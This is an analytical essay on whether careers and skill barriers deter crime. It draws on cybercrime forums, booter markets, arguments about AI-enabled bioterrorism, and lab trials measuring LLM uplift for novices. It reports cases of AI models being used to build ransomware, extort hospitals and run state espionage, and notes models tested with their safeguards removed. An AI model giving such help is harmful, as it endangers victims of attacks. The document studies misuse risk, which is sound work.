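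Posting on a cybercrime forum isn't in itself a crime. *Extending drift theory to cybercrime forum participation* (Paquet-Clouston and Vincendon, 2025) argues that participants can be neither fully law-abiding nor clearly involved in crime, and that researchers can confirm an offense only when someone openly admits to one.

If programmers drift into crime one job at a time, they may never weigh a criminal career against a lawful one. Each job brings in a little money and carries a small risk, and the first may only involve building a website for a client who says little about his business. They may depend on the money by the time the work is plainly criminal.

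Another expert told Paquet-Clouston about a security engineer who joined a criminal group because it paid better. He earned 1,200 euros a week, a high salary for his home country, and he moved his family abroad and built a house. Then his boss began to threaten him. By then he owed payments on the house and on a loan from a criminal lender, and no lawful job would have covered them. Opportunity cost, which can keep skilled workers out of crime, now deterred him from leaving it, because he would have had to give up a good income.

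### Professionals who had good jobs

Some people turn to cybercrime even though they have the kind of job that should deter them. In 2022, while Shakeeb Ahmed was a senior security engineer at an international technology company, he used his skills to take more than $12 million from two cryptocurrency businesses. One of the businesses offered him $600,000 to return its money, but he demanded $1.4 million and kept everything he had taken from it. In 2024 a New York court sentenced him to three years in prison.

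Ryan Goldberg managed responses to cyberattacks for a security company, and Kevin Martin worked for another firm, negotiating with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. In December 2025 both pleaded guilty in Florida to attacking American companies in 2023 with ransomware that someone else had written. One victim paid them and an accomplice about $1.2 million. Goldberg had told the FBI he wanted to get out of debt.

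Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, stole his employer's data in 2020 and demanded almost $2 million while posing as an anonymous hacker. At the time, he was on the team Ubiquiti had assigned to respond to the theft. He received a six-year sentence in 2023.

All four lived in the United States, which has plenty of lawful work for people with their skills and does not shield hackers from the police. They presumably expected to get away with it, and their jobs may have made them more confident, because they knew how companies investigate attacks and how much victims will pay. Each crime could also bring in several years' salary at once, and a career is much weaker protection against a payoff that large than against an extra $12,000 a year. Debt also matters, because someone who urgently needs money may care less about what he could earn over the next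 twenty years.

These cases are too few to measure how often such people offend. The United States alone has roughly 180,000 information security analysts and well over a million software developers, and almost none of them ever face charges like these. But Lusthaus notes that many former cybercriminals were never detected or prosecuted and now have good jobs in the technology industry.

### Can better prospects draw people away?

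Shim, Allodi and Massacci, in *Crime Pays If You Are Just an Average Hacker*, modeled a hacker who can either report software flaws to companies or put them into a kit of attack tools and sell it to criminals. In slightly different letters from theirs, an hour of each kind of work is worth

lawful work: aB + (1 − a)S

crime: (1 − d)Z + d(tZ − C)

where

- B is the best reward for lawful work, S is the lowest, and a is the hacker's chance of getting the best;
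- Z is what the kit earns if nobody stops it;
- d is the chance that defenders detect and disable it;
- t is the share of its working life that has passed by then;
- C is what detection costs the hacker.

In one version of the model, B is 1, S is 0.3, Z is 0.8, d is 0.1, t is 0.9 and C is 0.2. A hacker with an even chance of the best lawful reward would get 0.65 from lawful work and about 0.77 from crime. Lawful work pays better only for someone whose chance of the best reward is above about 67 percent, so crime attracts the average hacker but not the very good one. Detection alone would deter the average hacker only if defenders caught more than half of all kits instead of a tenth.

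The conclusion about skill depends on the assumption that a better hacker is more likely to get the best lawful reward but doesn't earn any more from crime. Kaspersky's figures suggest that he would earn more. The researchers also assumed that a hacker keeps his lawful income after detection because arrests are so rare. Their numbers are partly guesswork. In another version, they set Z at 1 and B at 0.8, which makes crime pay better even for a hacker who is certain of the best lawful reward.

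Bug bounties are payments that companies offer to anyone who finds and reports a flaw in their software. Two of Paquet-Clouston's experts recommended them as a lawful way for hackers to earn money, and bounties don't depend on local employers. But in the model, a large bounty mostly raises B, the reward for the best people. For a hacker with a one-in-five chance of the best reward, raising the lowest lawful pay does four times as much good as raising the highest by the same amount. Ordinary jobs with steady salaries are therefore likely to keep more people out of crime than a few very large bounties. A bounty would also do little for someone like Ahmed, who turned down $600,000.

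Diversion schemes try to reach young people before they have a criminal record. Britain's Cyber Choices and the Dutch police's Hack_Right steer young people who have started hacking, or seem likely to, toward lawful uses of their skills and eventually a job. Since 2023, a European network called InterCOP has brought together police from 26 countries to develop and evaluate such schemes. This approach makes sense for people in their teens and early twenties, who may not know they could earn a good living lawfully.

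There is little evidence of how well these schemes work. Lusthaus suspects that many future offenders could be diverted into lawful jobs, but he told the University of Oxford that "we lack data and rigorous study on this". In 2025 he was still calling for wider evaluation. A fall in offending among participants wouldn't prove that the schemes work, because many young hackers stop on their own as they get older and find jobs.

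The clearest measured result comes from a warning campaign. In late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency began showing online advertisements to people who searched for services that knock websites offline, telling them that using one was illegal. Ben Collier and colleagues at Cambridge found that the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Something else in Britain may have caused the difference, but if the advertisements did, they worked by making people more aware of the risk, not by improving their job prospects.

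Lusthaus wants similar schemes in the places that produce the most capable cybercriminals, along with investment and jobs from foreign companies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made that harder, though he thinks it could help in the long run if programmers who fled find work abroad. He also warns that people with convictions may return to crime if the technology industry refuses to employ them, since they no longer have a lawful career to protect. He does not propose hiring active criminals.

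## What happens when causing harm no longer takes skill?

Many cybercriminals can't program, so they buy or rent criminal tools and services from people who can. This trade, called *crime-as-a-service*, removed the skill barrier to some kinds of cybercrime years before AI models could help anyone write code. It therefore offers evidence of what people do when a harmful act no longer takes skill.

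### How a few people came to supply many

*Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes a market in which very few people find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them. A somewhat larger group packages and sells the programs. Many more people buy and use them, including some with no technical skill, who pay for a finished service.

From 2007, Zeus, a program that stole banking details, sold for several thousand dollars a copy, and buyers had to set it up themselves. After someone leaked the source code, the market for the program itself disappeared, so people with moderate skill began charging a monthly fee to set it up and maintain it for others.

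The best-studied service is the *booter*, a website that rents out denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. They first became well known as political protest, and small groups later used them for harassment. Booters made the attacks available to anyone. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that subscriptions start at a few dollars a month and that about $20 buys a month of unlimited use.

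A few operators could serve many customers. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, describes a British teenager who ran a booter called Titaniumstresser and carried out 594 attacks himself. The service reportedly carried out 1.7 million, nearly 3,000 times as many. Two men in Israel allegedly ran another booter, vDOS, which had tens of thousands of users and reportedly made more than $600,000 in two years.

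Good careers offer little protection against a market like this. Even if they kept 99 of every 100 capable programmers honest, the remaining one could sell attacks to everyone who wanted them.

The police have not managed to end this trade. *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Europol and national forces acted against three major services that rented out malicious software.

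### Who the customers were

Most booter customers seem to have been young people, many of them quarreling over computer games. Collier and colleagues found that attacks rose during school holidays. In research they cite, between 71 and 98 percent of the victims in four Western countries were home users, and more than half of the attacks lasted less than five minutes. Teenagers have also used booters to disrupt online exams. The police believe most customers are minors, so they tend to give warnings instead of prosecuting.

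The customers also took few precautions. When the police seized dozens of booters in December 2022, they redirected visitors to a page that Vu and colleagues hosted. Over the next seven and a half months, the page logged visits from 653,107 internet addresses, though the number of people is uncertain because one person can use several addresses and several people can share one. Only about 2 percent of visits came through a public service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network.

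*Booting the Booters* modeled attacks between June 2016 and April 2019 and estimated underlying growth of about 1 percent a week, or roughly two-thirds a year. By 2019 the largest booter was carrying out 30,000 to 50,000 attacks a day, according to Professional Security.

The number of customers seems to have grown too. Webstresser, then described as the world's largest such market, had more than 136,000 registered users when police closed it in 2018, according to Kelly's *DDoS Marketplace Shut Down After Europol Operation*. NightmareStresser, which the US Justice Department seized in September 2026, had more than 550,000, according to experts cited in Greig's *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (2026). In April 2026, police obtained databases from several services with a total of over 3 million accounts, The Hacker News (2026) reported. These figures cover different services,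 and many accounts may be duplicates or never used, so we can't calculate a growth rate from them.

A forecast of these attacks based on the number of skilled hackers with a grudge would have been far too low. Plenty of teenagers were willing to pay $20 to knock an opponent offline, but hardly any would have spent months learning how, so their motive didn't show until they could buy attacks cheaply. Many also wrongly believed that booters were legal, so they didn't think they were risking their future careers.

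### The boring work behind the websites

Running a booter takes more patience than skill. Collier and colleagues did 11 interviews with people involved in running booters and read discussions on criminal forums. They found that the work was mostly keeping servers running, moving the site when a hosting company banned it, and dealing with complaints. Many of the people doing it understood little about the systems they looked after and relied on rules of thumb. One former operator said that after almost a year, "I lost all motivation, and really didn't care anymore."

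The pay was often poor as well. Junior moderators on criminal forums worked unpaid or for small sums, often around $20 a month. Richard Clayton, one of the researchers, told KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that cybercrime is neither lucrative nor exciting for most people involved, contrary to what the public hears.

Managing the servers was boring, and few competent people were willing to do it. This limited the supply of attacks because many booters depended on the same few suppliers. One operator said 70 percent of his capacity came from other sites. Vu and colleagues found that ten booters received 97 percent of the automated requests through which attack capacity could be resold. When the operator of one of these larger services quit, several smaller ones could fail.

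So even after customers no longer needed skill, someone still had to do the tedious work. Collier and colleagues found that many groups hadn't automated this work because they lacked the technical ability. AI could help them automate it.

But boredom doesn't always reduce crime. KrebsOnSecurity notes that the creator of Zeus reportedly stopped supporting hundreds of customers, then built a far more sophisticated program for a few criminal groups.

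### What closures and arrests did

Closures and arrests reduced the number of attacks only for weeks or months. The first five rows of the table come from Collier and colleagues, and the last two from Vu and colleagues.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| **A large hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016** | 30% | 13 weeks |
| **A court sentences a teenager over vDOS, December 2017** | 24% | 3 weeks |
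| **Police seize Webstresser, April 2018** | 21% | 3 weeks |
| **A court sentences an author of Mirai, an attack program, October 2018** | 40% | 8 weeks |
| **The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018** | 32% | 10 weeks |
| **Police seize 48 booters, December 2022** | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| **Police seize 11 booters, May 2023** | No clear effect | – |

The longest-lasting effect came after an FBI agent spoke by phone with the owner of the hacking forum, who then removed its booter section and banned the advertisements.

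Police operations may not have caused all of these falls. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual dips in the number of attacks and then matched them to events, so they could have attributed dips to the police that had other causes. Some of the largest operations also took place around Christmas, when attacks often fall anyway. The differences between countries are better evidence that the police had an effect. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but rose by 146 percent in the Netherlands, probably because customers were taking revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

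Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May 2023 returned. The revived sites had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before, but the number of attacks recovered, so customers probably went elsewhere or found other methods. US authorities had already taken a web address from NightmareStresser in 2022, nearly four years before the latest seizure.

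Customers still face little risk of prosecution. The April 2026 operation led to four arrests and more than 75,000 warnings by email or letter, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). That is about one warning for every 40 accounts in the databases. Police action may be having some lasting effect, since Woollacott (2026) reported in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that attack numbers might be falling, though attacks were becoming more intense.

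Small obstacles put many customers off. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, although some of the others may have gone to another booter. The British police advertisements that seemed to stop the growth in attacks cost only a few thousand pounds, but their effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended. The police also set up fake booters. *Taking Down Booters*, the Cambridge researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that the fake sites deter people by making them wonder who runs the next site they try.

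These customers had weak motives, so a little trouble was enough to stop many of them. Removing the skill barrier therefore had a large effect, mostly by bringing in people who wanted to do the harm but not enough to learn how. Whether AI would cause a similar surge in mass killing depends on how many people want to kill on a large scale and are held back mainly by the difficulty.

### Why easier killing might not mean more killing

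There may be very few people who would cause serious harm if it no longer took skill. Driving a car into a crowd takes no special training, and hundreds of millions of people could do it today, but almost nobody does. If lack of motive already limits killing more than lack of skill does, giving more people the ability to kill would change little.

Amodei calls a version of this the best objection to his view and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. The objection is that AI might make many people able to carry out a biological attack without making them want to. He suggests several reasons they might not want to. An attacker could easily infect himself. A disease doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and it is hard to aim at particular victims. The work would also take months, and most disturbed people may lack the patience.

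Killers also seem to copy each other's methods, which Amodei describes as "a grotesque sort of fad". In his account, serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, then declined over the following decades as mass shootings increased. He says no change in technology caused the shift. That may be too strong, because DNA testing and better police work probably made it harder to kill repeatedly without getting caught.

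Attacks with vehicles are a better example. People had driven into crowds before, but after a man killed 86 people with a truck in Nice in July 2016, attackers used vehicles in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York over the next sixteen months. Trucks had been available for a century, but attackers now had a famous example to follow and terrorist propaganda encouraging them to follow it.

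Al Mauroni, who writes about policy on chemical and biological weapons, thinks a violent loner would choose a simpler method. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he asks why such a person wouldn't buy a rifle and attack a shopping mall. A biological attack would require the attacker to handle dangerous material safely and keep his plans secret throughout. Mauroni accepts that AI might help with some of the work, but thinks obtaining a suitable pathogen and spreading it effectively would remain big obstacles. He also challenges people who worry about terrorist groups to name one that wants to carry out such an attack.

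Mauroni's argument is about substitution. A person who wants to kill can choose between methods, and making a complex method easier matters only if he then prefers it to the simple one. In a very simplified form, he chooses the complex method if

s₂V₂ − E₂ > s₁V₁ − E₁

where s is his chance of success, V is how much he values success by that method, and E is the effort, delay and risk it involves. The subscript 1 stands for the simple method and 2 for the complex one.

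Suppose an attacker scores each method by multiplying its chance of success by the value he places on the outcome, then subtracting the effort it takes. The simple method has a 90 percent chance of success, an outcome he values at 10 and an effort of 1, so it scores 8. The complex method has an effort of 20, and AI raises its chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in two. If he values both outcomes equally, the complex method scores only −15 even with AI, so he still chooses the simple one. If he values killing on a vast scale at 1,000, AI raises the complex method's score from −19 to 480, and he switches to it.

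AI is therefore most dangerous when used by someone who wants far more deaths than simple methods can cause. Help with the complex method is of little use to a man who wants revenge on his coworkers or hopes to die in a gunfight. AI could also reduce the effort required, but in the first case he wouldn't switch even if the complex method took no effort, because it would still score only 5, compared with 8 for the simple method.

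Violent people choose rifles at a time when they can't make biological weapons, so Mauroni may be wrong to infer from that choice what they would do if they could. But if most of them simply wanted to kill as many people as possible, they would probably settle on the deadliest method already available. Their methods change with fashion instead, which suggests that most of them aren't simply trying to maximize deaths.

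### Rare motives, patient groups and new fashions

Amodei's main reply is that a single biological attack could kill millions of people, so even a very rare motive matters. In the invented country of 100 million adults, 10,000 had the motive to cause some terrible harm. Suppose AI gives them all the ability, but each has only a one in 100,000 chance of carrying out a successful attack in any year. The country would still have about a 63 percent chance of at least one successful attack within ten years.

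An attack can therefore be likely even when almost everyone who could carry one out does nothing, but how likely depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If each person's chance of attacking in a given year were one in 10 million, the chance of an attack within ten years would be only about 1 percent. That risk might still justify costly precautions against an attack that could kill millions, but it would not amount to the surge in attacks that booters produced.

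He also points out that not all attackers are impulsive loners. The September 11 hijackers spent a great deal of time and effort preparing, and Aum Shinrikyo kept trying to make biological weapons despite repeated failures. A group can divide the tedious work and keep its members going when one person would give up. This weakens the argument from patience but not the argument from motive. Most terrorist groups want something from a population, such as territory or support, and a contagious disease could kill the people they claim to represent. Amodei worries that more selective attacks may become possible, which would weaken this deterrent. Aum meets Mauroni's challenge, but the example is thirty years old.

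Motives can also change. If killers copy one another, a single well-publicized biological attack could make more people want to use the method, so it is only a little reassuring that few want to now. The anthrax letters of 2001 were heavily publicized and led to many hoaxes but no wave of similar attacks. The method may have had little appeal, or people may have sent hoaxes because they couldn't produce real anthrax.

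Amodei doesn't expect attacks as soon as they become widely possible. He thinks the danger builds up over several years and across millions of people. This makes his view hard to test, since a few years without an attack after capable AI became widely available would fit both his view and Mauroni's.

### From theft to mass murder

Crime for profit should respond more to easier methods than mass violence does. Many people want money, and a thief doesn't usually care how he gets it, so he will switch to whatever pays best. He can start with a small crime, learn from his mistakes and try again. His profits also pay for the next crime and attract people who sell tools. By contrast, someone planning a mass killing usually gets one attempt, and the method may be part of what he wants. Mocan and Unel found that falling wages increased property crime but not violent crime, which also suggests that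 practical incentives matter less for violence.

Booters were only partly about profit, however. Their operators wanted money, but most customers wanted to win a game or annoy someone. Making crime easier can therefore increase crimes of spite as well as greed, at least when the victim is out of sight and the harm seems trivial. Customers could tell themselves that their part was too small to matter. A person planning to kill thousands would find that much harder to believe, so we can infer almost nothing from the size of the booter surge about how many people would use AI for mass murder.

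Counting past offenders reveals little about how many other people want to cause harm, and this lesson carries over better. Before booters, the number of attacks reflected how many people had both the wish and the skill to attack, so it couldn't show how many had only the wish. For the same reason, the small number of past biological attacks is weak evidence that few people want to carry one out.

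Crime-as-a-service also depends on a human supplier, who may refuse to help. Some booter operators forbade attacks on schools, and the administrator of one illegal drug market banned fentanyl sellers because the drug was killing people. They were protecting themselves from the police as well as acting on principle. Someone who wanted help with mass murder would have to find a seller willing to take a far greater risk, and that seller might be a police officer. Running an AI model on their own computer would let them avoid both problems.

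## How far does AI help unskilled people do skilled harm?

AI can help an attacker by supplying knowledge, solving problems as they arise, replacing colleagues who might refuse or report him, and, if he is already an expert, speeding up his work. In biology, tests show that it gives novices large gains on written questions but small and uncertain gains in a laboratory. In cybercrime, people with little training have already used it to commit offenses they probably couldn't have managed without it.

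### Four kinds of help

A novice can now get some of a virologist's book learning by asking a chatbot instead of studying for years. This is the least new of the four effects, because libraries and search engines had already made much of that knowledge public. Amodei replies that Google never supplied all of it, and that by the end of 2023 AI models were providing more than Google could for some steps. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the nonprofit SecureBio similarly sees a stark difference between getting a complete answer to a typed question and hunting for the pieces, probably without success.

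Knowledge helps little when an experiment fails and the novice can't tell why. A student would ask her supervisor. If AI can diagnose the fault instead, the novice can skip much of the training, along with the supervision, professional norms and career that come with it. Of the four effects, this one would most weaken the protection that careers provide.

AI that can replace human colleagues helps experts as well as novices. Someone planning a large crime may need a programmer, a translator and a negotiator, any of whom might refuse for fear of losing their career or freedom. Amodei applies this argument to governments, observing that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that these people often have limits to how inhumane they will be.

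By making an expert faster, AI can lower the opportunity cost of a crime even if her salary and reputation stay the same. A crime that would have taken full-time work could be done in the evenings while she kept her job, which was enough to tempt the employed accountant in the earlier example. AI could also reduce the number of people who know about the crime, which would lower her risk of getting caught. None of this matters for a virologist who is horrified by the act and would not do it for any amount of money.

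### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But as one of the trial's researchers explained in a post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, nobody knew whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

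Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

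Both groups worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions and no human help. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure of success was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

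The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent would complete the core set without AI and 40 percent with it, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

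The other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was on a task that many people completed, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on this task. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

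Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the same model, the estimate for the whole core set was only 1.32, so the trial provides no evidence that gains multiply over a longer project. If they did, a 1.42-fold gain at each of three successive stages would make completing all three almost three times as likely.

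A real attacker could find the work harder or easier than the trial's participants did. The participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they tackled the tasks separately instead of as one project, which makes success look easier than it would be. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home, and used models that are now well over a year old. They were also paid volunteers with no wish to harm anyone. Someone with a grudge might keep going for two years or give up in the first week, and the trial can't show which is more likely.

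### Doubling or tripling

Amodei's figure for the same period sounds much more alarming. He says Anthropic's measurements as of mid-2025 showed that models might already be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Anthropic tightened its safeguards as a result.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The interval from the laboratory trial includes a doubling, and a tripling lies a little outside it. Hong and colleagues also counted people who completed physical tasks, whereas tests like Anthropic's have mostly graded written plans, often with very few participants. Anthropic has reasons both to understate and to overstate the effect, because it sells the models and argues publicly that the danger is serious.

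Amodei's multiplier doesn't show how many people would succeed, because he doesn't say what the chance of success was to begin with. Doubling the 6.6 percent in the trial would give about 13 percent, but doubling a chance of one in a million would leave the skill barrier almost intact.

In the same passage, Amodei says he thinks that models without safeguards are probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. That would be a much bigger change than a doubling. The laboratory trial doesn't support that claim for mid-2025 models, though Amodei was writing about the models of early 2026.

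### Why the gains shrank in the laboratory

AI helps novices a great deal with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without real experience of biology difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the question sets without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three.

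The comparison with experts may overstate how well the novices did, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A few participants also found some of the questions online. But a fourfold gain is too large for these problems to explain easily, and the novices achieved it with the same kind of mid-2025 models that made so little difference in the laboratory.

AI alone often did better than the novices using it, so they weren't getting as much out of the models as they could have. The laboratory participants also underused AI, and two in five of those who had it never showed it a picture of their work. The AI group's faith in its usefulness fell between the second week and the eighth, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy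 from a video than from text.

A lack of tacit knowledge only partly explains this result, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND, they re-examined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. One task began with choices of materials and method that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

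Many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made all the right choices in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41 percent, about twice the rate the original count implied. AI models had often given the others bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

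With better advice, about 25 people might have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate assumes that all 60 people who requested materials would have made the right choices and that 41 percent of them would then have succeeded. It is probably too high, because the people who spotted bad advice were likely more careful and better at lab work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

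Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio also doubt that hands-on skill is much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), they distinguish basic techniques, which they say a beginner can learn in days with supervision or weeks without it, from the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, including some in high school, take part in an annual genetic engineering competition.

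Those students had teachers, though, so the laboratory trial is a better test of people learning alone. Its results are mixed. More than half of the unaided novices completed one task that experts had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. But after eight weeks, about 94 percent of participants had not completed the core set. If Jia and colleagues are right that judgment is the real barrier, AI's effect depends on how well it can supply that judgment, and written tests have become a poor guide to this. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer provide any information about what new models can do. The recent gains were mostly on difficult questions thought to matter for real-world risks.

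No one appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The best evidence on what newer models add comes from tests with people who have doctorates.

### Experts may gain first

In April 2026, Anthropic published its safety tests of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used the new model made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than people with only the internet.

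Even the best plan contained two of the fatal errors, so none would have worked. The drop from 6.6 errors to 4.3 is real progress, but it doesn't make success any more likely until the number gets close to zero. The progress could look harmless for several generations of models and then matter a great deal. The numbers are also rough, since people using the still older Opus 4.5 made only 5.6 errors, perhaps because they had an extra day.

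More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model about dangerous scenarios. The typical specialist judged that it saved an expert meaningful time, and two compared it to consulting a knowledgeable colleague. Several said it helped most where they knew least, though one warned that people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. The model also tended to elaborate on bad ideas instead of challenging them, so a novice may spend months on an idea that an expert would often recognize as bad.

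Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wants to kill.

For a while at least, AI could greatly increase the number of people who are able to do serious harm but may be held back by their careers. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, so it must have well over 100,000 people with such training. Suppose only 5,000 of them have the specialist skill and access for a serious attack, and AI brings the other 95,000 or more up to their level. The number of people capable of one would grow at least twentyfold, but almost all of the newcomers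 would have careers, professional training and colleagues, which may restrain them.

AI would then break the link between being able to do harm and having a career to lose, but in stages. It would help other biologists first, then scientists and engineers in general, and finally people with no relevant education, including the loner Amodei fears. Until that last stage, the risk of losing a career would have to deter experts very reliably, because even a tiny share of such a large group could include someone dangerous.

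Forecasters seem to expect novices to account for only part of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they linked a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial to a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Suppose that a fraction n of the present risk comes from people whose chance of success would rise fivefold and that the rest of the risk stays the same. For the total to double,

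5n + (1 − n) = 2

which makes n one-quarter. The forecasters may not have reasoned like this. A model that helped novices so much would probably help experts more too, in which case the novices' share would be smaller still. These are also opinions about an event with very few precedents.

### Who has used AI for cybercrime?

The evidence on biology comes only from trials and forecasts, but there are real cases of AI-assisted cybercrime. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage. He worries less about them than about biology because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have some hope of keeping up.

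One early case closely fits his picture of the novice. In October 2024, a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a 25-year-old man who had used generative AI to create a computer virus, hoping to make money from it. He had no background in information technology, and he had little to lose because he was unemployed when the police arrested him. There was no sign that the virus had harmed anyone.

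Anthropic's August 2025 report on misuse of its models describes a more successful novice programmer. He sold ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, and Anthropic judged that he could not have built working versions without AI. He apparently had some experience of crime, since he knew where to find customers and what to charge them. AI helped him become a supplier in the crime-as-a-service market, where his customers needed even less skill than he did.

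The same report describes someone who used AI to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. It is hard to tell how much of this he could have done without AI. The clearer change is that one person did work that would normally have taken a team, so fewer accomplices could lose their nerve or talk to the police.

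North Korean workers posing as foreigners used AI to get and keep remote programming jobs at large companies, although some of them couldn't write basic code. Previously, North Korea had to train people for years before they could do this. AI gave these workers what looked like good careers, but their loyalty was to a hostile state, so an employer would have been wrong to rely on the fear of losing a good job to keep them honest.

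In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skill had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. He mostly gave up on well-protected targets and moved on to easier ones. AI let him attack far more victims than someone at his level could normally reach, but it doesn't seem to have made him an expert.

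Other users were already skilled. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to attack about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The model's output sometimes included false findings, which experienced operators are better able to notice. The next month, Japanese police arrested a 17-year-old on suspicion of using ChatGPT to help attack a chain of internet cafés. Press reports said he had taught himself programming from an early age.

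The known cases include novices, experts and people somewhere in between, and AI helped all of them. A group that was already capable ran the most ambitious operation. The number of cases of each kind doesn't show whether AI helps one kind of offender more than another, because an AI company chooses which cases to publish and sees only its own users, not people who run other models on their own computers. It also has to guess a user's skill from his conversations, and someone who asks simple questions may be a beginner or an expert working outside his specialty.

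Failed attempts are even harder to see, because a novice who asks for help, gets nowhere and gives up after a week leaves almost no trace. The cases that come to light therefore make AI look more useful to beginners than it is. Court cases also have the opposite problem, because the police are more likely to catch careless offenders than skilled ones. A fair measure of uplift would compare everyone who tried with AI against everyone who tried without it, but nobody has those numbers for crime.

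Criminal forums provide evidence that doesn't depend on AI companies, but this evidence also has gaps. When the security company Sophos read several forums in 2023, it found much less interest in AI than in cryptocurrency and many doubts about the tools' quality. Models have improved greatly since then. Forums may also become a worse guide as AI gets better, because people who can get help from a model have less reason to ask other criminals for it in public.

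Unskilled people could rent cyberattacks long before chatbots existed, so AI helps them only if it offers more than that cheap, well-organized market does. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon has no such market, and his realistic alternatives are to study for years or find an expert willing to help. Even moderately good AI could therefore change his prospects more than a cybercriminal's, if it could get him past the laboratory work.

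## Could AI weaken skilled workers' reasons to stay within the law?

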